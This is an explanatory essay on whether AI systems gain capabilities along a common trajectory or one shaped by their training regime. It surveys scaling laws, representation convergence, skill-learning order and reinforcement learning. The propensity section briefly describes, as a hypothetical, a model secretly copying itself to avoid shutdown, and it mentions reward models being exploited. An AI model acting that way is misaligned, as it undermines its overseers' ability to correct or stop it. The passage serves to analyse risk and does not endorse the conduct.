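# Do AI systems gain capabilities along one trajectory, or does the path depend on how they are trained?

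## What it means for AI systems to share a trajectory

Most forecasts about artificial intelligence extrapolate from how capable past systems were. That works if future systems improve in roughly the way earlier ones did, but developers keep changing their training methods. Every such forecast therefore depends on whether past trends remain a guide to progress when a new training method appears.

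The question became pressing in late 2024, when reasoning models arrived, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, points out that developers introduced heavier reinforcement learning, written-out reasoning and more computing power per answer within the same few months. A change in trend at that point therefore has several possible causes.

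A model's training regime is the objective, data, training stages and computing power used to produce it. A trajectory is the order in which capabilities appear, how fast they improve and where they end up, either within one training run or across a series of models. The dispute is over how much the regime determines the trajectory.

### How developers make a current model

A language model is a mathematical function, typically with billions of adjustable numbers. It takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Training changes the numbers step by step to raise or lower some measured quantity, and the stages of training differ mainly in what that quantity is.

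Pretraining, the first stage, teaches a model to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. Each training step makes the model assign a slightly higher probability to the token that actually came next. Leading companies publish little about this stage, but the Allen Institute for AI has released the data, code and intermediate versions of its Olmo 3 models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, then 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen code, mathematics and general knowledge, then a shorter stage for handling long documents.

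Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text and does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of the prompt "What is the capital of France?" A base model might continue the pattern with "What is the capital of Germany?" Post-training is everything developers do to the model after pretraining.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) keeps the pretraining objective but applies it to example answers, so the model learns to predict a good reply to a question, such as "Paris" when asked for the capital of France.

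Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) optimises a score that stands in for human preference. People compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns from their choices to score each answer. In this scoring system, the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−d), where d is A's score minus B's, so a one-point lead means a 73% chance and a two-point lead means 88%. The language model then learns to write answers that score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) pursues the same goal without a reward model, by training the language model directly on pairs of better and worse answers. It optimises how much more probability the better answer has gained than the worse one since the start of that training stage.

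Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model to give answers that pass an automatic check more often. In one of Lambert's examples, the problem is to add up the prime numbers below 20. A short program extracts the final number from the response and gives a reward of 1 if that number is 77 and 0 otherwise. For code, the checking program runs tests on what the model wrote. The model attempts each problem several times, and the update makes the successful attempts more likely. This repeats over the same problems, sometimes hundreds of times.

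Developers can use distillation at almost any point in training. It trains a student model to match the outputs of a teacher, usually a stronger model. This matters for any comparison between companies, because a model trained on a rival's outputs may resemble the rival's model for that reason alone.

Developers combine these stages in very different ways. OpenAI trained InstructGPT in 2022 with about 10,000 example answers, then a reward model, then RLHF. The Allen Institute trained Tülu 3 in 2024 with about a million examples and a million preference pairs, and finished with RLVR on about 10,000 prompts. The Chinese company DeepSeek centred the training of its R1 model on RLVR, which it ran until scores stopped improving. By 2026 several developers were training separate specialists and distilling them into one model (nine specialists for Kimi K3, more than ten for Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra).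 Lambert finds that training recipes have become more varied as the number of tools has grown.

Where developers have published figures, pretraining took most of the effort. Olmo 3's larger reasoning model took about 47 days of pretraining and 9 days of post-training, though the leading companies have been devoting a growing share of training to reinforcement learning. Two developers may therefore train their models in much the same way for most of the process and quite differently for the rest.

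Researchers can track a model's progress by running benchmarks on its checkpoints. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved at one point in its training, which researchers can test later. *OLMo* (2024) describes the first release in the Olmo series, which included more than 500 checkpoints saved at intervals of 1,000 training steps.

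Pretraining loss is a base model's average error in predicting the next token of unseen text, and it involves no tasks. It is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in four would have a loss of ln 4, or about 1.39. Its perplexity, e raised to the power of the loss, would be 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely tokens each time. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* acknowledges that long reasoning before an answer can make a model far more capable without lowering its loss.

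### Order, pace and end state

The claim that AI systems follow one trajectory may mean that they gain abilities in the same order, that they gain them at the same pace, or that they end up with the same abilities. One of these can be true while another is false. For example, models from two invented laboratories, North and South, might have the following scores out of 100.

| Month | North, coding | North, mathematics | South, coding | South, mathematics |
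|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 6 | 80 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| 12 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |

North worked on coding first and South on mathematics. Both laboratories would score 20, then 50, then 80 on an index that averaged the two benchmarks, so their curves would be identical. Their models improved at the same pace and reached the same end state, but gained the two skills in opposite order. That difference hardly matters for some purposes, but it matters a good deal to someone who has to decide in month 6 whether either model can write software that breaks into other computers.

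Other combinations are possible. If South had followed North's order but taken two years, the laboratories would share an order and an end state but not a pace. If South's mathematics score had stopped rising at 50, the laboratories would reach different end states, even if their earlier progress had looked alike.

Claims about pace also face a problem with units. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no existing measure of AI capability has equal steps, as degrees Celsius do. In one of its examples, a rival's chance of beating you on a mathematics test rises from 50% to 73%, then to 88%. Each increase is one point on the scale that reward models use, but the two increases may not be equal gains in mathematical ability.

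The objection is strongest against claims that progress has sped up or slowed down, because stretching the scale can turn a straight line into a curve. It is weaker against claims about delay, because if South reaches each of North's scores eight months later, stretching the scale doesn't change that delay.

Claims about end states are hard to test because benchmarks have a maximum score. Two models that both score 98% on a benchmark may be equally good, or one may be far better at harder problems that the benchmark leaves out. Epoch AI built its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which merges many benchmarks into one score per model, partly so that models could still be compared after individual benchmarks had saturated. But a merged score can hide the order in which capabilities were gained, as the example of the two laboratories shows. Nobody has yet seen a final state either, because development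 is still going on. In practice, the claim is about whether differences between systems shrink as they improve.

It also matters what researchers compare. Within one training run, they can compare checkpoints to see which abilities came first. Between runs, they can change the random seed (the number that fixes chance elements such as the order of the data) or a single ingredient of the training. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) uses this kind of design on OLMo 2. Each stage begins where the previous one ended, and the treated model and its control go through identical post-training. Olmo 3 allows another comparison because its developers trained one base model in three ways: for long reasoning, for short direct answers, and with reinforcement learning without prior SFT.

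A company may change the data, model size, methods and computing power together from one generation of models to the next, so a smooth trend across generations doesn't show that capabilities rose smoothly during any single training run. Even perfect agreement among a hundred runs of one training recipe wouldn't show what another recipe would have produced.

### What a model can do and what it tends to do

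The gains discussed so far are all gains in capability. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) defines a capability roughly as something a model would usually succeed at if it tried. A propensity is a behavioural tendency. A model that knows how to instruct someone in making a biological weapon but refuses to do so has the capability without the propensity.

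A capability can't be observed directly. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) distinguishes competence, which is having the capability, from performance, which is showing it on a given occasion. A low score can mean that the model lacks the capability or that the test didn't elicit it.

Capabilities and propensities also affect success differently. In the usual statistical model of a test, the chance of success rises steadily with ability. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) argue that this model cannot be right for propensities, because too much of a propensity can do as much harm as too little. They use a hill-shaped curve instead, so success is likely only when the propensity falls within a range that suits the task.

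Their example is a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30, and a 1% chance of $500. The average payoffs are $10, $15 and $5, so the $30 option is best. A reckless model chooses the $500 option and an over-cautious one chooses the $10, so both do badly even if they are good at arithmetic.

"The same trajectory" therefore means something different for propensities. Capabilities have a direction, so one system can be further along than another, which isn't true of a propensity such as caution. For propensities, it makes more sense to ask whether different training regimes push models towards the same tendencies. Companies shape some tendencies on purpose, so models with equal capabilities could easily differ in their tendencies.

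Instrumental behaviour requires both ability and inclination. It includes acts that help with many different goals, such as gaining resources or avoiding shutdown. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, capable agents with very different goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate ones. To copy itself in secret before a shutdown, a model must be able to recognise that a copy would serve its goal, be able to make one, and be inclined to do so. Better planning improves only the ability, so evidence that AI systems share a trajectory of capabilities would not by itself show that their instrumental behaviour develops in the same way.

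*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) makes the same distinction for risk assessment: tests of dangerous capabilities show what harm is possible, but judging how likely it is also requires tests of propensity. Propensity tests are harder to design. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young object to the common method of describing a scenario and asking the model what it would do, because a working agent would have to infer the situation from emails, chat messages and files, and would then act instead of picking an option. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) uses terms such as "shutdown avoidance" strictly as labels for outputs that meet a scoring rule, with no claim about inner intent. This usage is safer because a behavioural test records only outputs.

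### Deep and contingent readings

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI gave two explanations in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, while trying to interpret a statistical breakdown of benchmark scores.

One possibility, called the deep world, is that a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated. Developers can then improve a model only by raising that ability, which makes the model better at everything. Another possibility, called the contingent world, is that there are many separate abilities, and each takes its own work to improve. Scores still rise together in this world because customers want models that can do many things, so developers work on all the abilities at once.

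There is historical evidence for both views. AlphaGo, DeepMind's go-playing program, was superhuman at go and could do nothing else, as we would expect if abilities are separate. Early large language models suggest that abilities are connected. Their developers trained them only to predict the next token of fairly unsorted web text, and the models overtook specialised systems on one language task after another.

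The readings have different implications for the order of gains, their pace and the end state. If one ability lies behind everything, as the deep reading holds, the order should be much the same everywhere, because a system can do a task once its ability reaches the level the task requires. Pace could still differ, since a company with more computing power might progress faster. If abilities are separate, the order depends on what developers choose to work on. Developers may still make similar choices, because they sell to the same customers, compete on the same benchmarks and sometimes distil from the same teacher models. Imitation and common incentives would therefore produce the same shared order that the deep reading predicts.

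The two readings lead to different forecasts when a new training method appears. On the deep reading, a method that improves mathematics should also improve law and medicine, so the old trend may continue or steepen. On the contingent reading, the method improves only what developers apply it to, and the general trend lasts only as long as they can afford to apply it to everything, because, as Burnham puts it, every percentage point "must be paid for".

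He notes that benchmark scores look roughly the same in both worlds. He suggests finding a benchmark that measures something unusual and has not leaked into the training data, then checking whether scores on it rise along with scores on other benchmarks. But outsiders don't know what a model saw in training, so it is hard for them to tell what counts as unusual for it.

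## Theories that predict one path, and theories that predict many

The deep and contingent readings describe patterns in benchmark scores but don't explain how training would produce them. Several theories of training propose a mechanism. Some predict one path and others predict many, but they deal with different things (a model's prediction errors, its internal workings, the skills it learns from data), so some of them could be true together.

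### The scaling law for pretraining loss

Pretraining loss falls in a regular way as developers make models larger and train them on more text. A widely used formula for this comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), which introduced a model called Chinchilla:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

Here L is the loss at the end of training, N is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) and D is the number of training tokens. The other five letters are constants, which researchers estimate by training many models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitting the curve to the results.

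E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. For example, nobody can be sure how a sentence that begins "My favourite colour is" will continue. A/N^a is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the extra loss from training for a limited time on a limited sample of text.

The Chinchilla team estimated that E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so the formula gives a predicted loss of 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94. A model four times as large, trained on a quarter of the text, would need about the same computing power but have a higher predicted loss, 1.98. Gopher, an earlier model, had roughly those proportions, and Chinchilla beat it in 51 of the 57 subjects of MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions.

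In principle, the constants depend on different things. E depends on the text, so it should differ between computer code and conversation. A and a depend on how well a given architecture can approximate the text's patterns, and B and b depend on how efficiently the training procedure learns from it. In practice, researchers estimate all five together from one training recipe, and a change of data or architecture could shift any of them. Simple theoretical cases suggest values of about 0.5 for the exponents a and b, but the exponents aren't fixed, and the Chinchilla paper recommends that developers look for methods that raise them.

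Some features carry over between recipes. When the Chinchilla team repeated part of the analysis on a different collection of web text and on code, the best balance between model size and data hardly changed. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) fits the same formula to diffusion models, which produce text by a different process. The exponents were similar, but the best amount of data for a given compute budget was 2.2 to 6.7 times as much as under Chinchilla's rule. These fits also involve some selection. *Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs* (2026), for example, uses only the lowest-loss run for each combination of model size and data, so its curve describes only well-tuned training.

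The scaling law therefore supports a common path in a modest sense, that training runs should show diminishing returns of the same general shape, at a pace that varies with the recipe. With Chinchilla's constants, doubling the model's size removes 21% of the loss due to size, and doubling the data removes 18% of the loss due to data. But the formula has no terms for individual tasks, so it doesn't predict which abilities come first.

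### Whether equal loss means equal ability

If models with the same loss could always do the same things, they would all gain abilities in the same order. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found that their own models did perform alike at the same loss. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens, and ran 12 English and Chinese benchmarks on checkpoints saved about every 43 billion tokens. They also trained 28 smaller models on varying amounts of text. When they plotted scores against loss, models of all sizes fell on the same curve for each benchmark. A small model that had trained for a long time did as well as a large model that had reached the same loss quickly.

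On eight benchmarks, scores rose steadily from the start. On the other four, which consist of exam questions and mathematical word problems, models did no better than chance until their loss fell to about 2.2. If this held for every developer's models, anyone could tell from a model's loss which abilities it had, and all models would gain abilities in the same order.

The experiment can't establish that much, because all the models shared the same training text, architecture and tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens). Du and colleagues found similar curves in published results for two other series of models, LLaMA and Pythia, but those comparisons were also between models in the same series.

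The assumption doesn't follow from the scaling law either. Pretraining loss is an average over all kinds of text, while a benchmark score depends on the probabilities a model gives to the right answers on that benchmark. Suppose half of the test text is code and half is prose. One model has a loss of 1.5 on code and 2.5 on prose, and another has the reverse, so both average 2.0. But the model that is better at code typically gives the correct next token of a program a probability of about 22%, while the other gives it about 8%. Du and colleagues themselves note that average loss can differ from loss on a particular task. They add that if a model's training text contains nothing like the benchmark, its score depends on how well it generalises, which may vary with its size.

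Later work found such cases. *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) reports that models with the same loss on held-out text can score differently on benchmarks. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) found that changing the training data shifts the relationship between training loss and loss on tasks, but changing the architecture barely does. In chemistry, *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) describes settings where loss alone failed to predict performance on later tasks.

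OpenAI defends a broader link between loss and intelligence with an argument from compression. For comparisons between companies, though, it is safer to rely on the narrower result that equal loss is good evidence of equal ability when the training data is the same. Leading companies rarely disclose their data. They also use different tokenizers, so their losses per token aren't directly comparable.

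### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Models might also become alike internally. A neural network turns each input into a long list of numbers, called a representation, and inputs the network treats as similar get similar lists. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks trained on different data, with different objectives and architectures, are converging on the same representation of the world. They named the idea after Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. On this view, images and text are both shadows of one reality, and capable models recover that reality from either.

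Huh and colleagues suggest three pressures towards convergence. Few representations work well for many tasks at once, so a model that has to do more tasks has fewer options. Larger models can represent more functions, which makes them more likely to find the best solution if there is one. Neural networks also tend to find simple solutions, a bias that the researchers expect to grow with model size, so large models shouldn't each arrive at a different complicated solution.

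There is also a mathematical argument, which assumes that every event corresponds to exactly one image and exactly one sentence. Any two events would then appear together as often in images as in text, so a model that learns to treat things as similar when they occur together would learn the same pattern of similarities from either source. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that real data doesn't meet this assumption. An image can't easily express "I believe in the freedom of speech", and a sentence leaves out most of what is in a photograph.

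"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" measured similarity between image models and language models using 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. For each image, the paper compared the ten other images that the vision model represented most similarly with the ten whose captions the language model represented most similarly. The score was the share of the ten that matched, so an image with three matches would score 0.3. Better language models had higher average scores, which was the main evidence for convergence across types of data. The highest average was only 0.16 out of 1, compared with about 0.01 expected by chance.

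Later tests have weakened the hypothesis. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed that some measures of similarity rise with model size even when the models' representations have nothing in common. Longer lists of numbers produce more accidental similarity. Models with more layers also have more pairs of layers to compare, and researchers usually report the best-matching pair. To correct for these effects, Gröger and colleagues estimated their size by shuffling the captions so that they no longer matched the images. After the correction, the correlation with language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for one common measure of overall similarity, but stayed near 0.85 for the nearest-neighbour measure that Huh and colleagues used. Gröger and colleagues concluded that models are converging on which items are neighbours, but not on the distances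 between them.

Agreement between vision and language models may be weaker still. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the neighbour test with far more images and captions. In a collection of 1,024, the nearest match to a photograph of a car may be the only other car. In a collection of millions, the vision model can pick a car in the same pose while the language model picks a caption about the same make of car. Agreement between one vision model and one language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008 when the collection grew to 15 million. Pairs of models that worked with the same type of data kept scores of 0.35 to 0.62. When Koepke and colleagues counted the nearest 1% of items as neighbours, instead of the nearest ten, agreement across data types held steady. The models seem to share broad categories but organise the details differently. The neighbours that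 survived the correction by Gröger and colleagues were also of this broad kind, since ten items out of 1,024 is about 1%.

Koepke and colleagues also checked whether newer language models had continued the trend. Agreement with the vision model levelled off on benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge, but the trend partly continued on two older measures that are closer to plain text prediction. Other researchers have found that results depend on the data used in the test. Koepke and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Tjandrasuwita and colleagues in which agreement varied with how much information the two types of data shared. *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion* (2026) describes a way to choose images that raise or lower the measured agreement. According to *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026), researchers still don't agree on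 what the shared representation would be.

Koepke and colleagues gave six language models captions of images from the same category, and the models largely agreed on which captions were most alike, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. So language models may converge with one another even if they don't converge with vision models. Training on overlapping web text could explain this just as well as learning about the same reality. Huh and colleagues themselves mention that researchers tend to aim for human-like systems and to prefer designs that suit existing hardware, which would make models more alike for reasons that have little to do with the world.

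The hypothesis is about where models end up, and two models could arrive at the same representation after learning things in a different order. Sharing a representation of the world also wouldn't give them the same goals, which is what the instrumental convergence thesis is about.

### The quantization model

The order of learning is central to a theory by Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*. They propose that a model's knowledge consists of separate units, which they call quanta. A quantum might be a fact, or a skill such as continuing a numbered list. A model either has a given quantum or lacks it, and it learns the most frequently useful ones first. (This has nothing to do with the more common use of "quantization" for storing a model's numbers less precisely.)

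In one version of the theory, a model learns a skill once its training data contains a certain number of examples. Suppose skills A and B each require 10,000 relevant documents, and two developers mix their data differently.

| | How often A appears | Documents needed to learn A | How often B appears | Documents needed to learn B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mix one | 1 in 1,000 | 10 million | 1 in 100 | 1 million |
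| Mix two | 1 in 50 | 500,000 | 1 in 200 | 2 million |

The model trained on mix one learns B first, and the model trained on mix two learns A first. After 1.5 million documents, each has a skill that the other lacks. After 10 million, each model has both skills. The data changes the order and pace of learning but not the end state. But if training stopped at 5 million documents, the model trained on mix one would never learn A.

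The theory also explains how models can follow such different paths and still have similar loss curves. Michaud and colleagues assume that the frequencies of skills follow a power law, in which the k-th most common skill is needed in proportion to 1/k^(1+c) for some positive constant c. Once a model has learned the n most common skills, its remaining avoidable loss comes from the rarer ones and is proportional to 1/n^c. If c is 0.4, a model trained on ten times as much data learns about five times as many skills, which roughly halves its avoidable loss. Because the loss depends only on how many skills the model has learned, the curve would look the same if the skills were ranked in a different order.

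They tested this on an artificial problem with 500 subtasks, some of which appeared much more often than others. In each subtask, a small network had to work out whether three particular digits in a string of 100 zeros and ones included an odd or even number of ones. The networks learned the subtasks roughly in order of frequency, and learned each one quite abruptly, while the average loss fell smoothly.

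The evidence from real language models is weaker. Michaud and colleagues found that in the Pythia models, predictions of most tokens improved at several model sizes instead of in one jump. They interpret this as a sign that each prediction depends on many small skills, but concede that learning may simply be gradual. They also grouped 10,000 of a small model's predictions by the skill each appeared to require. The group sizes followed a power law with an exponent of about −1.24, while the theory predicted −1.08. The method's margin of error was at least 0.2, so this is a weak test.

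Frequency alone can't determine the order, because some skills depend on others. In *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026) propose that a model next learns the skill with the highest ratio of frequency to difficulty, where difficulty depends on what the model has already learned. Calculating x^8 from scratch is hard, for instance, but much easier for a network that has already learned to square numbers. In the example above, A is four times as common as B in mix two. If A were more than four times as difficult as B, the model would learn B first in both mixes.

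Difficulty therefore tends to make models learn tasks in a common order, while differences in data make that order vary. Minniti and colleagues showed both effects in small networks, using simple tasks and more complex tasks that could build on them. They kept the tasks the same and varied how often each kind appeared. When the two kinds appeared about equally often, networks learned the simple tasks first. When the complex tasks appeared five times as often, networks learned most of those first, by a more direct route.

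The worked example's timing is less reliable than the order in which it predicts skills will be learned. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) argues that learning time is inversely proportional to a skill's frequency only under the simplest training rule, stochastic gradient descent. Chinchilla, like many language models, was trained with a more complex rule.

### Why reinforcement learning could split the path

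In pretraining, a model can learn from every token, while in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) it learns only from its own attempts. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) describes the basic method. For each attempt, the method takes the change that would make that attempt more likely and multiplies it by the attempt's reward, then averages the results to get the update. If every attempt earns zero, the update is zero and the model learns nothing.

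How much a model gains from reinforcement learning therefore depends heavily on its starting ability. Suppose two base models make eight attempts at each problem, and one succeeds on 20% of attempts and the other on 0.1%. The stronger model will have at least one success to learn from on 83% of problems, and the weaker one on 0.8%. The same training could greatly improve the stronger model and leave the weaker one almost unchanged, even if a benchmark had shown only that both usually failed.

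*What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) describes a test of four training methods on a path-finding problem that the base model never solved. None of the methods produced a single success, although the researchers ran two of them about five times longer than the others. All four worked on a version of the problem that the base model solved about 20% of the time.

Developers can sometimes get around this by giving partial credit. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, recommends graded rewards because all-or-nothing rewards often leave a model with no direction in which to improve. But two of the methods that failed on the path-finding problem did score intermediate steps. They based each score on how often attempts that continued from that step succeeded, and because no attempts succeeded, every step scored zero.

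Gains also depend on which tasks can be checked reliably. A program can't verify that an essay is insightful, for example. *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025) uses automatic checks for tasks with definite answers and a trained reward model for open-ended ones. *What Broke & Why* warns that reward models are more expensive than automatic checks and easier for the trained model to exploit. We might therefore expect reinforcement learning to improve mathematics and coding more than other abilities, especially in models that had already gained some skill in them during pretraining.

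Reinforcement learning could change the order of abilities from that of earlier models while keeping it much the same across companies. Mathematics and code are easy for every company to check, so if companies start with similar base models and reward similar tasks, their models could all change in the same way.

### What would count against each theory

A well-tuned series of runs would count against the scaling law if its loss levelled off far above the predicted floor, or fell below it, with no change in data or method. A sudden improvement after a change of method would be weaker evidence against the law, since researchers could keep the formula and estimate new constants. That flexibility makes the formula hard to refute, so the fairest test is to predict the loss of a large run before it begins.

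Researchers have found base models that have the same loss on the same text but clearly different abilities, so equal loss does not always mean equal ability. The assumption could still hold among models trained on the same data. A difference in ability between two such models with equal loss would count against this narrower claim if it were larger than the variation between repeated runs.

The Platonic hypothesis would be weakened if stronger models stopped growing more alike or started to grow apart. The similarity between language and vision models has levelled off, which is evidence against the strong version. Developers could put a version limited to language models to a harder test by training capable models on text with little overlap. If those models organised the same sentences differently, shared data would better explain the agreement seen so far.

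The quantization model predicts that AI systems learn skills earlier when those skills appear more often in the training data. Researchers could test this by swapping the frequencies of two unrelated skills of similar difficulty and training again. If the retrained system still learned the skills in the original order, frequency would not determine that order.

The argument about reinforcement learning would be much weaker if base models with very different starting success rates ended up with the same abilities after the same training. It would also be weaker if rewards for mathematics alone improved essay writing and legal advice as much as they improved mathematics.

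## What repeated training runs show

Researchers can test these theories by retraining a model with one part of the setup changed and the rest held fixed. They also need repeats that change only the random seed, because two runs of the same setup never produce identical models. If a new dataset moves a score by three points and a new seed moves it by four, the dataset may have made no difference. Repeated training is expensive, so nearly all of this evidence comes from small models.

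### Image classifiers

The method is older than today's language models. An image classifier sorts pictures into categories, and developers train it on the same labelled pictures many times over. Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall (2020) asked in *Let's Agree to Agree* whether different networks learn the pictures in the same order. They trained many networks from different seeds and recorded, after each pass through the data, what share of the networks classified each picture correctly. A picture's score was that share averaged over all the passes. Pictures scored close to 1 if all the networks learned them early, and close to 0 if the networks learned them late or not at all.

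Hacohen and colleagues found that separately trained copies of a network got nearly the same examples right at each point in training. This held for 27 copies of an image classifier called ResNet-50 and for copies of a text classifier that sorted programming questions by topic. The overlap suggests that the copies learned the examples in a similar order. If ten networks each classified 60% of pictures correctly but had learned in unrelated orders, about six of the ten would be right on a typical picture, whereas if they had learned in the same order, all ten would be right on the same 60%.

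Different architectures also learned the pictures in a similar order. Picture scores from two separate groups of ResNet-50 networks had a correlation of 0.99. The correlation was 0.97 between ResNet-50 and DenseNet, another architecture, and 0.87 between ResNet-50 and AlexNet, an older one that makes nearly twice as many errors. ResNet-50 first learned the pictures that AlexNet could learn, then learned others that AlexNet could not.

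Hacohen and colleagues tested whether this shared order could come from the pictures alone, with some being easier for any method. They trained AdaBoost, which combines many simple classifiers and is not a neural network, on one of the same collections. Its order had a correlation of only 0.35 with that of the networks. They also built artificial data on which the networks did not share an order. One set contained striped patches in 12 overlapping classes, and another contained points from two heavily overlapping clouds. The shared order also disappeared when they shuffled the labels on real photographs, so that the networks could only memorise them.

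Hacohen and colleagues do not establish what makes a picture easy to learn. One plausible explanation is that real photographs vary widely in difficulty, while the artificial examples are all about equally hard, so networks learn them in a random order. That would fit the theory of Minniti and colleagues, in which differences in difficulty lead networks to learn examples in a more similar order.

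In *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold*, Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2023) measured paths in more detail, using the probability a network gave each category, not just whether its answer was right. Their main dataset had 50,000 training pictures in ten categories, so each checkpoint's predictions formed a list of 500,000 probabilities, which the researchers treated as a position in space. Training starts near a point they call ignorance, where every category gets 10%, and moves towards the truth, where the correct category gets 100%.

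Networks train at different speeds, so comparing them at the same training step would confuse differences in speed with differences in path. Mao and colleagues instead measured each checkpoint's progress along the most direct line from giving every class equal probability to being certain of the correct one. They then compared two networks at equal progress and averaged the gap between their predictions over all levels of progress.

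Researchers trained neural networks in 2,296 configurations, varying the architecture, size, optimiser (the rule for adjusting a network's numbers) and regularisation (measures against overfitting). They saved about 151,000 checkpoints. Three dimensions captured 76% of the structure in the distances between checkpoints, and 50 dimensions captured 98%. The training paths therefore lay close to a surface with few dimensions, inside a space with vastly more. Even networks that had first learned random labels soon joined the same path. Larger networks followed much the same path as smaller ones of similar design, but moved further along it with each update.

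Within that surface, the paths differed most by architecture, then by optimiser. Regularisation made little difference. The architectures differed more clearly on pictures the networks had not trained on, where networks of the same architecture tended to make the same mistakes.

These results support a common order, but some of the agreement comes from the set-up. All the networks were learning the same correct answers to the same pictures, so successful runs had to end with similar answers. Comparing the networks at equal progress also removes differences in how fast they learned. Mao and colleagues never changed the subject matter of the data, so their ranking of causes can't show whether data matters more than architecture.

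### The order in which language models learn

Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) ran a similar comparison on text in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*. They trained a transformer, which is the standard architecture, and two alternatives, Mamba and RWKV, from six seeds each. A transformer can access every earlier token, while Mamba and RWKV carry forward a running summary of the text. For each seed, they trained all three architectures on the same text in the same order.

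Michaelov and colleagues compared the models with n-grams, which are simple counting methods. A 1-gram predicts words from their overall frequency, a 2-gram also uses the previous word, and a 5-gram uses the previous four. All the models' predictions first resembled word frequencies, then 2-grams, then longer patterns. They found the same sequence in published models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, trained on two different datasets. In their own runs, the probabilities that the three architectures gave to the same words had correlations of at least 0.93 from step 80 onwards.

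Models can differ even when the correlation between them is high. For example, two models might rank words in the same way while one is far more confident than the other. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, therefore compared the probabilities that models gave to every possible next token. They used Pythia, a series of open models, with five seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters.

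Untrained models make similar predictions because they all give every token about the same probability. The Pythia runs became more alike until about step 256, as they learned word frequencies. They then moved apart until about step 2,000, as each began to use context in its own way. After that, the larger models slowly grew more alike again, while the smallest ended about as far apart as they had started. On rare words, runs ended further apart than they had started. Loss fell throughout, even while the runs were moving apart.

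The most direct evidence on task-like abilities comes from Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*. They wrote 91 simple tasks, such as turning "run" into "running" or finding a number in a short passage, and tested checkpoints of open models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters on them. They recorded when each model first reached 80% accuracy on each task, then compared the order in which the models reached that threshold across tasks.

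Across 45 pairs of models, the correlations ranged from 0.64 to 0.93 and averaged 0.81. The models learned copying first, then simple changes to words, then translation, then harder tasks that combined several steps. The order was similar even for Amber and Crystal, with a correlation of 0.87. These two models came from one project but trained on very different mixtures. Amber's was mostly natural language, while Crystal's had much more code.

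The agreement depends on how the researchers defined learning. When Liu and colleagues counted a task as learned once a model reached a given fraction of its own best score, the correlations fell substantially. They argue that the fixed threshold is better, because a weak model can reach that fraction without being able to do the task. But they also tied all the tasks that a model never learned at the end of its order. Tasks that were too hard for both models in a pair therefore counted as agreement, which may have raised the correlations.

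Some of the paper's tasks also combined simpler ones, such as changing a word's form and then capitalising it. In 54 of 76 cases, models learned the combination no earlier than its parts, as we would expect if skills build on one another. In 19 cases they learned it before one part, and in three before both.

*Logic Before Language* (2026), a study of training on formal proofs before ordinary text, cites Liu and colleagues among others and summarizes this literature as finding "broadly consistent" trajectories across seeds, model families and training mixtures. That is a fair description of the average order in which models learn many simple tasks, but it is less accurate for individual skills.

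### When identical recipes succeed or fail

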